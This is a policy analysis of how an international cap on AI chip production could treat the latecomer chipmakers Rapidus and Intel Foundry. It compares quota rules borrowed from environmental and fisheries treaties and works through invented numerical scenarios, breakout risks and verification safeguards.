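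If the four kept their present tonnage in 2027 and the total followed the new advice, about 114,000 tonnes would be left for the others, compared with 61,000 in 2026. But the four could insist on keeping their percentages, and then they would take most of the increase.

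## What would each rule give Rapidus and Intel Foundry?

A quota rule that helps a new chipmaker like Rapidus may not help an established one like Intel that wants new customers. Rapidus has not begun commercial production, so it has no past output on which to base a limit. Intel has made chips for decades, but mostly its own processors, so its limit would depend on which chips the treaty counts.

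### Rapidus in December 2026

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus to make advanced chips with technology licensed from IBM. It has one factory, in Chitose on Hokkaido. Construction began in September 2023 and the pilot line started in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

Most of Rapidus's money comes from the Japanese state. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026) reports that the industry ministry approved another ¥631.5 billion in April 2026, which took government support to about ¥2.4 trillion. Tom's Hardware gives about ¥2.9 trillion, probably because it includes money the government has planned but not yet approved. Tom's Hardware also reports that Rapidus needs roughly ¥5 trillion to reach stable production.

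The Japanese government is Rapidus's largest shareholder and can veto its major decisions. It has only about 11.5 percent of the votes, but its shares convert to a controlling stake of roughly 60 percent if the company does badly. A state agency also owns the buildings and equipment and leases them to Rapidus. If a treaty left the factory idle, Japanese taxpayers would bear most of the loss.

Rapidus plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year. It needs that increase because the fixed cost per wafer is about four times as high at 6,000 a month as at 25,000. By mid-2026 the company was in talks with more than 60 possible customers and had quoted prices to around ten, but none had committed to a large order.

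Rapidus's first products are chips of the industry's newest generation, called 2-nanometre. The company planned to start mass-producing two versions in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). The standard version is for cars and robots, and the high-performance version is for AI data centres.

On 3 December, Nikkei Asia reported that the AI version would be delayed to fiscal 2028 or later, as summarized in Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026). The standard version keeps its date, but Rapidus will probably produce little of it at first, since most large orders are likely to be for AI chips. Rapidus confirmed the delay the same day, according to a Reuters story relayed in 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026).

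Rapidus blames its customers' rising demands, which have complicated its process design kit (the technical information a chip designer needs before using a foundry). It now expects to deliver the standard kit in early 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028.

Customers are only part of the explanation. Reports in November said that Rapidus had missed a summer target for working SRAM cells, the small memory circuits inside every advanced processor, and that its yield (the share of chips that work) was improving slowly. Rapidus replied that its research was confidential and that it still aimed to start mass production in fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). Three weeks later, the fiscal 2027 target applied only to the standard chips.

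Starting with the easier product is normal, and TSMC does it too (环球网, *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货*, 2026). But TSMC is already making 2-nanometre chips in volume for Apple.

Rapidus also plans a second factory to make a later generation of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that construction should start in 2027 and mass production around 2029. When SiliconANGLE (2025) asked about a similar report, Rapidus said it did not comment on rumours.

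### Intel Foundry in December 2026

Intel Foundry had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). The figure includes sales to other parts of Intel, so it does not show how large its contract business is.

On 18 November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced manufacturing process. The customer, which Intel did not name, will use an improved version called 18A-P, according to Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*. Intel began making small trial batches with 18A-P in June.

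This customer may not have been the first. The Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel has not explained how the two deals differ. 박 (2026) notes in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* that Intel also has not disclosed how many chips the new customer wants or when production will start. Treaty negotiators could learn very little about Intel Foundry's future output from such an announcement.

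Unlike Rapidus, Intel already has large modern factories. Its Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona, opened in 2025 and makes 18A wafers. It can process twice as many wafers a month as the first phase of TSMC's Arizona plant, according to *Intel's Fab 52 is bigger and better equipped than TSMC's Arizona facilities* (Tom's Hardware). Another factory, Fab 62, is due to follow on the same site.

Intel has become more cautious about building. In 2024 it planned to invest more than $100 billion in four American states over five years. By October 2025, Tan was saying that Intel would "only add capacity when we have committed external demand", Manufacturing Dive reported. Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran short of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

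The US government agreed in 2025 to take a stake of nearly 10 percent in Intel, at $20.47 a share, according to the Arizona Technology Council. SoftBank, one of Rapidus's founders, bought a $2 billion stake in Intel at about the same time. If the US government still holds its shares when talks on a cap begin, American and Japanese negotiators will each represent a government that owns part of one of the latecomers.

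### What goes into the baseline

Negotiators could make Intel a large producer or a very small one just by choosing what to count.

| What the cap limits | Intel's baseline | Rapidus's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All wafers made with advanced processes | Large | Zero, apart from test wafers |
| AI chips only | Probably small | Zero |
| Advanced wafers made for other companies | Very small | Zero, apart from test wafers |

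Intel's main data centre product is the Xeon, a general-purpose processor that often sits beside AI chips in a server. It is not an AI chip in the usual sense, so a cap on AI chips alone would not cover most of what Intel makes.

The broadest measure, a freeze on all advanced wafers, would suit Intel best. Suppose Intel makes 30 units of advanced wafers a year, 28 for ordinary processors and 2 for AI chips. Under this freeze, it could switch 10 units from processors to AI chips, raising its AI output from 2 to 12 without exceeding its limit. A freeze on AI chips would hold that output at 2. However, the switch would mean giving up processor sales at a time when Intel cannot make enough Xeons.

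Rapidus has the opposite interest, because a cap on all advanced wafers would stop it from making chips for cars and robots as well as for AI. A narrower cap would not cover standard chips, so the factory could at least open, although without the products most of its customers want. Some chips would be hard to classify. For example, Rapidus is helping to design a small AI accelerator for use outside data centres, and negotiators would have to decide whether the narrower cap covers it.

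A limit set in wafers would also penalize poor yields. If the market leader gets 80 working chips from a wafer and Rapidus gets 40, a quota of 3 units of wafers would give Rapidus half as many working chips as it would give the leader. A limit set in finished chips would avoid this, but inspectors would have to count chips rather than wafers.

Moving the baseline to a later year would help Rapidus less than one might expect. Until December 2026, it could have hoped to be making AI chips by early 2028. Under the new schedule, a baseline of calendar year 2028 might include thousands of its standard wafers but hardly any AI chips. TrendForce (2026) mentions plans for customer-designed test chips by late 2026, but these would add almost nothing to a baseline.

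Counting factories by location rather than by owner could hurt Rapidus as well as Intel. TSMC is building a second factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which should start making 3-nanometre chips around 2028. Under that rule, Japan's allowance for unfinished plants would cover both projects, and Tokyo might have to choose between Rapidus, a domestic start-up, and TSMC, a foreign company with a much better record. Counting by owner would put TSMC's plant under Taiwan's limit instead.

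### One cap, four producers

Suppose states agree to a treaty that caps world production of AI chips at its current level, 100 units a year. The leader makes 90 units, the runner-up 8 and Intel 2. Rapidus makes none but is building a factory that could make 3. These numbers are invented, although the leader's share resembles TSMC's share of the most advanced chips.

For the ten-year delay, assume that Rapidus makes 3 units when the treaty starts and then grows by 30 percent a year. Only Rapidus counts as a latecomer, and the other three may not expand.

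| Rule | Leader | Runner-up | Intel | Rapidus | Total | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain freeze | 90 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 100 | Rapidus and the Japanese state |
| Construction allowance, total may rise | 90 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 103 | States that wanted the lower total |
| Construction allowance, total stays at 100 | 87.4 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 100 | Mainly the leader |
| Reserve of 5 percent, with 3 units used | 85.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 3 | 98 | Mainly the leader |
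| Purchase of 3 units from the leader | 87 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 100 | Rapidus, or whoever funds it |
| Ten-year delay, in its last year | 90 | 8 | 2 | 41.4 | 141.4 | States that wanted the lower total |
| After the delay, with a baseline from its last three years | 90 | 8 | 2 | 32.6 | 132.6 | The same states, and Rapidus, which must cut |
| Ten-year delay with a ceiling of 5 | 90 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 105 | The same states, but much less |
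| Assured supply of 3 units to Japan | 90 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 100 | Rapidus, and customers elsewhere |

Every rule in the table either leaves Intel's figure at 2 units or lowers it by a tenth of a unit, because the rules help producers that are building a first factory. To gain from any of them, Intel would have to persuade other governments that it is a newcomer, even though it already has some of the world's most advanced factories.

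### The freeze and the unfinished factory

Under a plain freeze, Rapidus would own a nearly finished AI chip factory that it could not use for AI chips. Intel would be only slightly better off. If its new 18A-P customer turned out to want AI chips, Intel could make them only by cutting back on the 2 units it already makes.

A construction allowance changes this for Rapidus and takes little from the others. It raises the total by 3 percent. If the parties want to keep the total at 100 units, they multiply everyone's limit by 100/103, which takes 2.6 units from the leader, 0.2 from the runner-up and less than 0.1 from Intel. Rapidus ends up with 2.9 units, enough to almost fill its factory.

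The size of the allowance depends on what the factory can make. If 3 units correspond to the planned 25,000 wafers a month, the 6,000 it would start with correspond to about 0.7. Rapidus would claim 3 units, but it has yet to show that it can make the AI version, so other governments might reasonably offer 0.7 and promise to review it later.

Rapidus could probably meet conditions like those the Montreal Protocol set for half-built plants. Its factory was well under way before anyone negotiated a cap, and in 2025 Japan changed a law so that the state could buy shares in the company. The Protocol gave owners about three years and three months to finish. With the same interval, a chip treaty adopted in December 2026 would set a deadline in about March 2030. Rapidus's schedule is "fiscal 2028 or later". Fiscal 2028 ends a year before the deadline, so Rapidus would have some margin unless it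 finishes much later than that.

The second factory would not qualify if construction starts in 2027. Rapidus would then have a right to make one generation of chips in one building, and would have to fit any newer generation into the same limit.

Intel would find the allowance awkward to use. The deal announced in November would add nothing to Intel's limit, because a customer's order is not a contract to build a factory and Fab 52 is already running. Intel's best claim would be Fab 62. If inspectors accepted that Fab 62 is under construction and could make 4 units of AI chips, the total would rise to 107. If the parties then scaled everyone back to 100, Intel would get 5.6 units and Rapidus 2.8, while the leader would fall to 84.1.

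Tan's policy of waiting for customers before adding capacity is sensible in an ordinary market, especially for a company that has cancelled several factories. Under this rule, though, the policy would leave Intel with a smaller limit than a rival that had started building without customers.

### The reserve and the market

The 5 percent reserve at first gives Rapidus about the same output as the construction allowance, but the reserve comes entirely out of the existing producers' combined limit, which falls from 100 units to 95. The leader loses 4.5 units, the runner-up 0.4 and Intel 0.1.

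Rapidus can fill only 3 of the 5 units, so 2 remain. If the parties keep them for later, the world makes 98 units and Rapidus can use the remaining 2 as it expands. If the parties instead return them each year in proportion to past output, the leader gets most of them back and ends with 87.3 units, almost exactly what it would have under the scaled construction allowance. The advantage of a reserve for Rapidus is that it can still draw on it if it finishes late, whereas it could lose the whole construction allowance by missing a completion deadline.

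Intel might also apply to the reserve, arguing that its contract business is new even though its factories are not. If it received the 2 leftover units, its limit would rise from 1.9 to 3.9. But if Intel asked for 4 units and Rapidus for 3, the total of 7 would exceed the reserve. If the reserve were divided in proportion to their requests, Intel would get about 2.9 units and Rapidus 2.1, leaving Rapidus's factory almost a third empty. Extra claims from Intel would therefore harm Rapidus much more under a fixed reserve than under a construction allowance, where the leader absorbs nearly all of the adjustment.

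Buying 3 units of quota from the leader also keeps the total at 100. The leader would want at least the profit it could have made on those chips, and a company with few competitors and full order books would probably ask for more. If the leader makes a profit of 10 per unit, Rapidus would have to pay at least 30 a year, and it would gain only if it could earn more than 10 per unit itself. A new factory with low yields is unlikely to earn that much, so in practice the Japanese government would be paying the leader to produce less.

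Intel could buy quota in the same way and might get more for its money because its factories already exist. It would need to cover only the price of the quota and the cost of making the chips. If factories counted by location, the American government could also let TSMC's Arizona plants transfer part of their limit to Intel without asking any other country for quota, though TSMC would surely want to be paid.

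### Ten years of growth

The delay gives Rapidus far more than any other rule. If its output grows 30 percent a year, it passes 11 units in the fifth year and 41 in the tenth. Over the ten years Rapidus makes about 166 units, more than the whole world was supposed to make in a year and a half. With a construction allowance and no growth, it would make 30 units over the same period.

Such growth is very optimistic. If 3 units is one factory making 25,000 wafers a month, then 41 units is nearly fourteen such factories, and Rapidus has not yet raised enough money for the first. At 10 percent a year, Rapidus would reach only 7.8 units. A company gains much less from permission to grow if it lacks the customers and capital to use it.

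Rapidus's limit at the end depends on the baseline. If the parties set the limit at its average output over the last three years (24.5, 31.8 and 41.4 units), as the Montreal Protocol in effect did for developing countries, it would be about 33 units. Rapidus would have to cut its output by a fifth, because it had been growing quickly. If the parties used the original baseline of zero, Rapidus would have to shut down.

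Every late start also lowers the final limit.

| When Rapidus makes its first 3 units | Output in year ten | Limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| When the treaty starts | 41.4 | 32.6 |
| One year later | 31.8 | 25.0 |
| Two years later | 24.5 | 19.3 |
| When the treaty starts, but with 10 percent growth | 7.8 | 7.1 |

Rapidus has just announced a delay of at least about a year for its AI chips. A one-year delay would lower its annual output by 7.5 units for as long as the treaty lasted, so the company and its government would have a strong reason to rush the process into production or ask for more time.

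To accommodate the growth, the other parties would have to accept either a higher total or less production of their own. If they let the total rise, the treaty would allow 141 units instead of 100 in the tenth year, and about 133 thereafter. If they held it at 100, the three existing producers would have to share the 59 units remaining after Rapidus's share, and the leader would fall from 90 units to about 53.

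The growth would be larger still if Intel also qualified for the delay. Growing at the same rate from 2 units, Intel would reach nearly 28 in the tenth year, and the world total would be about 167. Intel's limit afterwards would be about 22. Intel gains a great deal only under this rule, which would have to treat it as a beginner for ten years.

A ceiling of 5 units removes most of the problem. Growing 30 percent a year, Rapidus would reach it in the second year of growth, when its output would otherwise be 5.07. From then on it could replace old machines and improve its chips but not increase its output. Over ten years it would make about 49 units rather than 166, and the total would never exceed 105. If Intel qualified for the same ceiling, it would reach it in the fourth year, and the total would then be 108.

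A ceiling of 5 would let Rapidus fill its first factory and two-thirds of a second one the same size. Rapidus would therefore do better to build a smaller second factory or expand the first.

### Chips without a factory

Assured supply would serve Japan's chip users but not its chipmaker, Rapidus. The leader would reserve 3 of its 90 units for Japanese customers at an agreed price, and Rapidus would make no AI chips.

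The customers might be happy with this, because they would receive chips from a proven process now instead of waiting until 2028 or later for one that Rapidus has yet to finish. Fujitsu, which TrendForce says is developing a dedicated AI chip for servers, could have the leader make it. Buyers in other countries would lose the 3 units or pay more for what remained.

Rapidus would get nothing from the arrangement, and Japan would still depend on foreign factories for its AI chips.

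Other governments could offer to pay for the unused factory. Reuters puts the state support so far at $15 billion, which gives a rough idea of the cost. That is about 65 times the $232 million that the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund promised China and India together for closing their CFC factories. A smaller payment could cover only the equipment that Rapidus could not use for standard chips or sell to another chipmaker.

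Intel would have little to claim under either offer. The United States already has the leader's Arizona factories as well as Intel's own, and Intel would not have to close anything. It would lose the outside AI customers it had hoped to win, but nobody can reliably value orders it has not yet received.

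## Which of these rules would transfer to chipmaking?

Neither of the two AI proposals with production caps has a clause for late chipmakers. The official measures reported in 2026 mostly concern who may buy AI chips, not how many a factory may make. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) describes a November measure that lets the US Commerce Secretary decide which buyers need extra safeguards. We can therefore judge only by analogy how the older rules would suit Rapidus or Intel, and the answer depends on how much chips resemble refrigerants, uranium or fish.

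### Five tests

The first question is whether the treaty phases the product out or only caps it. Every new CFC plant in a developing country had to close by 2010, so the extra output was temporary. An AI chip cap would probably have no such deadline. Scher and colleagues would let factories keep replacing old chips, so a latecomer could use an extra unit of quota every year for as long as the treaty lasted.

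Wealth also affects whether these rules would transfer. Poor countries got time and money because they had done little of the damage and could not easily pay to repair it. Japan and the United States are rich, and neither is new to chips. Both are trying to recover a position they lost. *Japan Seeks to Revitalize Its Semiconductor Industry*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Japan aimed for self-sufficiency in semiconductors until at least the 1990s.

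Most of these treaties give limits to states, which divide them among their firms. Japan could therefore give an allowance meant for Rapidus to TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, and the United States could give one meant for Intel's plants in Arizona to TSMC's plants there. A rule reliably helps a particular latecomer only if it applies to a specific firm or plant.

Other parties will let a latecomer grow more readily if that growth can be reversed. This is easier in fishing, where a fleet can catch less next year, than in chipmaking, where a factory costs billions whether it runs or not and its engineers keep what they have learned.

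Finally, treaties often give countries special terms to get them to sign. China and India got theirs because they could have expanded CFC production outside the Montreal Protocol. The United States could defeat a cap on chip production by staying out, and Japan could at least make one much harder to run.

| Rule | Product phased out? | Recipient poor? | Who holds the right? | Can others reverse the growth? | Did the treaty need the recipient? |
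|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay for developing countries (CFCs) | Yes | Mostly | State | Yes, all plants had to close | Yes |
| Allowance for half-built CFC plants | At first only halved | No | State | Partly | It helped |
| Iceland's smelter rule | No | No | State, for specific plants | The rule expired in 2012 | No |
| EU reserve for new factories | No | No | Firm | Yes, if the plant closes | No |
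| AI chip output cap | No | No | Undecided | With difficulty | Yes |

### Developing-country status

The ten-year delay would transfer worst to chipmaking. It worked for CFCs because refrigerator makers could switch to substitutes, so demand fell before the delay ran out. Buyers of AI chips have no substitute. A country that spent ten years building chip factories would still have eager customers at the end, and it would fight to keep every factory open.

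South Korea and Singapore kept the delay after they became rich, so one could argue that it was always more about bargaining power than poverty. But both had at least qualified as developing countries. If Japan could claim that status for chips, so could India or Vietnam, with a much better argument. The parties would then have to cope with several fast-growing industries at once.

A growth allowance with a fixed ceiling keeps the useful part of the idea, which is permission to expand, and drops the open-ended part.

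### An allowance for unfinished plants

A construction allowance tied to a fixed date would suit chipmaking much better. It does not depend on a country being poor, inspectors can check the building site, and each producer can use it only once. Rapidus could probably meet conditions like those in the Montreal Protocol.

The rule would still need some changes to work for chipmaking. The Soviet Union's CFC plants lost their extra quota within about five years because the members phased CFCs out. A chip allowance would last, so overestimating a plant's capacity would do more damage, and officials would have to measure capacity more carefully.

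They should also count machines rather than buildings. A chip factory is a large clean room that its owner fills with machines over several years, and it can look finished from outside when it is half empty. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a plant needs complete, qualified production lines, service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment. A sensible rule would count machines that the owner had installed, or ordered and partly paid for, by a date before the talks began.

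One trade rule considered in the US is an example to avoid. According to RCR Wireless' *US mulls 1:1 chip production rule*, the US government considered making chipmakers produce as much at home as their customers import. A company that pledged to build a new American plant would get credit for the plant's capacity until it opened. That is a reasonable way to attract investment, but under an output cap it would reward companies for announcing plants. Analysts also warned that the plan could favour firms that already had American factories. Intel would do well under such a rule, and Rapidus, which has one plant and little money of its own, would do badly.

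The allowance should belong to the plant. If Rapidus went bankrupt, its allowance should lapse rather than pass to whichever company the Japanese government preferred. Otherwise a failed factory would be worth buying just for its allowance.

### Iceland's rule and the EU's reserve

Iceland's exemption under the Kyoto Protocol was written for a case quite like Rapidus, with one large plant in a country that had very little existing output. Its main conditions would transfer easily. A country could qualify if it made less than, say, 1 percent of the world's AI chips in the baseline year and the new plant would raise its output by more than 5 percent. The exemption would have a fixed maximum, and the country could not sell any unused part of it.

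Japan would pass both tests if it made almost no AI chips in the baseline year. The United States would fail if negotiators counted factories by location, because TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. It would also fail if they counted by owner, because Intel's 2 percent in the invented example would still be too much. Negotiators could raise the threshold to 3 percent to let Intel in, but other governments would notice that they were rewriting a rule for small producers to suit one of the world's largest chipmakers.

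Iceland could also argue that its exemption helped the climate, because its smelters ran on clean electricity. Rapidus chips are no safer than TSMC's, so Japan's best equivalent argument is that production should be less concentrated in Taiwan, where a war or an earthquake could stop most of the world's supply of the most advanced chips. A small plant in Hokkaido would not replace Taiwan's production, but other countries would gain something from having it.

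A new-entrant reserve also passes most of the tests. It can give the right to a firm, it does not require the firm's country to be poor, and it keeps the total fixed. The difficulty is political, because most of a chip reserve would have to come out of TSMC's limit, and Taiwan might not be a party to the treaty. The EU can take allowances from factories because their governments are members and voted on the rules. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the treaty through a side arrangement, as it does with the nuclear treaty. The parties would then be taking quota from Taiwan, which had no vote, and giving it to countries that did. Taiwan would have good reason to refuse, and a cap cannot work if the largest producer refuses it.

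Buying quota avoids this, since TSMC would get paid, but it leaves the newcomer dependent on its main competitor.

### Payment for an idle factory

A fund could compensate Japan for a plant that the cap left idle. This would reverse the Montreal Protocol's arrangement, under which Japan has been a donor to the Multilateral Fund. Poorer countries would probably be unwilling to help pay Japan for closing a chip factory.

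The states that want the cap and the producers that profit from it are the obvious candidates to pay compensation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would cover the treaty's regular budget. If compensation came from this budget, Chinese taxpayers would help pay Japan not to make chips. The Chinese government might consider that worthwhile but would find it hard to defend at home.

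A levy on existing producers seems fairer. Suppose the cap raises prices so that the leader earns an extra 2 on each of its 90 units, or 180 a year. A levy of one sixth of that would raise 30, which equals the profit Rapidus would lose if the cap kept it from selling 3 units at a profit of 10 each.

The sum should be fixed in advance and cover only machines in place by the cutoff date. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to build plants in order to be paid for closing them. But CSIS reports that the Japanese government has called its chip programme possibly the "last chance" for a strong position in the world market, and payment would not replace that chance. Payment therefore works best as a supplement to an allowance, for the part of a plant that the allowance does not cover.

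### Promised chips

An assured supply would meet a country's need for chips but not its wish to own factories, and recent policy suggests governments care a great deal about the factories. Companies that receive Japan's chip subsidies must produce in Japan for at least ten years and put domestic customers first during a global shortage. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, the Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term.

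Governments also have reason to doubt such promises. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* reported that American officials had drafted a rule requiring US permission for nearly all AI chip exports. According to a Fudan University analysis, the government withdrew the draft before issuing it. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act, a bill in Congress, say it would get scarce chips to American users faster. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* warns that the paperwork could delay deliveries to everyone, including foreign customers. Both measures would have affected Japan, though neither was aimed at it in particular.

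In December 2025, Japan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries with important roles in chipmaking. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, predicts that members will come before ordinary customers in a crisis, but the group's declaration is not binding.

A foreign company's factory on Japanese soil is a reasonable compromise, and Japan already has one. RIETI's *Chips in Japan*, from a Japanese research institute, contrasts Rapidus with TSMC's plants in Kumamoto, which got more than $8 billion in subsidies and quickly met their construction targets, and describes Kumamoto as the lower-risk strategy. Those plants give Japan jobs and a supply of chips that its government can protect in a shortage, though the most valuable knowledge stays with TSMC. If the parties guaranteed Japan a share of Kumamoto's output, they would meet most of its practical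 needs, but Rapidus would get nothing.

### How much leverage does Japan have?

Japan could ask for more than a small exporter usually gets because other countries' factories need its products. The Elcano Royal Institute says that Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery for chipmaking. The institute counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region controls over 65 percent of the world market.

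Such a position is powerful because chipmaking has so many steps. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites the OECD's finding that making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. If one chemical runs out, production can stop. A chip treaty that controlled equipment would also need Japan's machine makers to cooperate.

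Japan would find this leverage hard to use. If it stopped selling materials to Taiwan, its exporters would lose their best customers. Rapidus depends on American technology and Dutch machines, and Japan relies on the United States for its defence. Japan has already accepted many of the American restrictions on chip exports to China, and threatening to stay out of a treaty the United States wanted would be a much bigger step than refusing those restrictions.

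The proposal by Scher and colleagues suggests that Japan could better use its leverage to seek a seat on the Executive Council, which they expect may add states with "specific leverage over AI development". A seat would be worth more to Japan than a few extra units of quota, because amendments need only the Council's consensus and other parties can only recommend them. Japan could then veto a later change that took its allowance away.

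Intel has a weaker claim than Rapidus to be treated as a newcomer, but it would not need these rules. Its sponsor, the US government, is far stronger than Rapidus's and would have a seat and a veto from the first day.

### The breakout objection

The best argument against all these allowances is that a chip factory is much more dangerous than the chips it makes. AI chips usually last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the treaty, build a supply chain, and then withdraw.

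Suppose a country owns 12 units of AI chips, and 3 units wear out each year. If it leaves the treaty without a chip factory and nobody will sell to it, it has 9 units after one year, 6 after two and none after four, so the other states can wait for its supply to run out. If it has a factory that makes 3 units a year, its stock stays at 12. It can also expand the factory once inspectors have left.

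The objection holds even if a country joins in good faith, because a new government might decide a decade later that the treaty no longer serves the country. By then, the other parties would have helped it gain trained engineers, working machines and nearby suppliers, the very capability they had signed the treaty to control.

New producers also make the rest of the treaty harder to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chip registries and export controls are feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. It names Samsung and Intel as TSMC's only rivals in 2023. Intel is therefore already one of the three companies, while Rapidus would be a fourth. As a preparatory step, Scher and colleagues recommend keeping advanced AI chip development and its supply chains in a small group of countries.

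States would have little time to respond to a breakout. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers that holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time depends on how long the follower would need to catch up. In the model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, dropping below the critical level at about 19 months. A country that already had a factory when it left the treaty would skip the slowest step of a breakout.

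Rapidus's small size would not be enough to justify special treatment either. If it used a tenth of its planned 25,000 wafers a month for large AI chips and got 30 working chips from each wafer, it would make 900,000 chips a year. That is about 4 percent of the world's stock of frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million, citing a count by the research group Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues write about existing chips that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not only from their share of the total.

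### The clauses on equipment and research

Scher and colleagues address this worry in Article VI of their draft. Parties could normally sell each other AI chips, with the treaty's technical body tracking each sale. But every transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the treaty.

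The rule covers transfers within a country as well as between countries. If Rapidus wanted to buy an etching machine from a Japanese supplier for its AI chip line, either China or the United States could therefore veto the sale. Even a generous quota would be of little use to a company that could not get the machines to fill it.

However, the clause has a large gap. It restricts equipment for AI chips but lets parties freely trade equipment for other advanced chips, and many machines can make both. Rapidus plans to start with standard chips, so it could order machines for those and later use them for AI chips. Closing the gap would mean requiring the Council's approval for equipment for all advanced chips, including those in cars and phones, which would give two governments a veto over a much larger industry.

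Article VIII could stop a latecomer even if it had a quota and machines. The article's list of restricted research includes advances in making AI-relevant chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones. The treaty's research division would either prohibit each activity or class it as controlled, which means that officials monitor it. If the division prohibited Rapidus's work, Japan could no longer fund it and IBM could no longer help with it.

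It is unclear whether catching up counts as an "advancement". TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips, so Rapidus would be learning to do what others can already do. But a better yield would be an advance for Rapidus, and it would add to the world's supply of chips. The draft says it restricts only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, which supports the narrower reading, that catching up doesn't count. The notes also explain the ban partly by the danger of new ways to make untracked chips, whereas inspectors would be tracking every chip from Rapidus. Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It*, another version of the treaty, applies to any research on its list, which would leave Rapidus less room to argue that its work is allowed.

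A ban on new processes could even help Rapidus if the ban exempted existing ones. TSMC keeps improving, so the process Rapidus is trying to match will be out of date by the time it succeeds. If everyone had to stop at today's best process, a latecomer could eventually match it. Without the exemption, the ban would fix the present ranking, with TSMC in full production and Rapidus still developing its process. For a company with poor yields, the exemption may matter more than the size of its quota.

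Japan would have some say in this, because every party would send a representative to the research division. But each Council member could veto changes to the definitions. The treaty's director-general could also move the boundary of restricted research for thirty days without asking the Council first, if he or she thought delay would be dangerous.

### Replies and safeguards

The breakout argument applies to existing producers too. The United States already has Intel's factories and TSMC's Arizona plant, and it could leave a treaty with far more capacity than Japan would gain from Rapidus. A rule that blocks a new factory but leaves existing ones alone protects the countries that could break out most easily. This complaint is fair, but it supports inspecting everyone rather than adding factories.

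A factory like Rapidus's would also be less useful on its own than the objection suggests. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory from other companies, and it needs advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten say TSMC has no packaging rival of comparable scale or yield. The factory would also need foreign engineers and spare parts. If suppliers cut it off, its output would probably fall before long. A country determined to break out could stockpile parts and memory beforehand, so the inspectors would need to watch those purchases too.

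These points reduce the danger but do not remove it, so a growth allowance would need limits of its own.

The most important rule that would transfer is a ceiling on total output, which should be measured in computing power, not wafers or chips. If a company may make 900,000 chips a year and each new chip is twice as fast as the old one, the company can double the computing power it produces without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues already measure groups of chips in "H100-equivalents", meaning the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, and a production limit could use the same unit.

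An expiry date would be harder to transfer. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if limits on AI training had a fixed end date, developers could spend the time before it preparing to expand. An end date on a growth allowance, by contrast, would deter investors if Rapidus had to shrink when it arrived. Rapidus should instead keep the capacity it had built and proved by that date, and lose only the unused part of its allowance.

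The parties could release the allowance in stages as the plant reaches each milestone. A schedule for a maximum of 3 units might look like this.

| Deadline | What the plant must have done | AI chip output then allowed |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | Installed its first production line and admitted inspectors | Test chips only |
| End of year 3 | Sold working AI chips to a customer | 0.7 units |
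| End of year 5 | Filled most of that quota and installed the remaining machines | 3 units |
| End of year 7 | Shown how much it can actually make | That amount, up to 3 units |

Rapidus has already postponed its AI chips once, so it would want dates that allow for further delay, while the others would want strict ones. A single extension of about a year, in return for a smaller maximum, seems a reasonable compromise.

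Inspection is feasible now, though expensive. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the verification methods they studied need years of further work, but that physical access can often replace them. A new chip factory has an advantage because it can leave room for cameras and counting points while it is still installing its machines, which would be much harder to do later in a crowded clean room. The IAEA advises the builders of nuclear plants on how to make them easier to inspect, and chip factories could be planned the same way.

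Of the safeguards, control of the equipment answers the breakout objection most directly. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking machines as well as chips would strengthen control over factories as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. Under Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country must give twelve months' notice before it leaves, and in that time hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. The draft defines advanced chips as those of the 28-nanometre generation or newer, so if Japan left, it would also lose factories that have nothing to do with AI.

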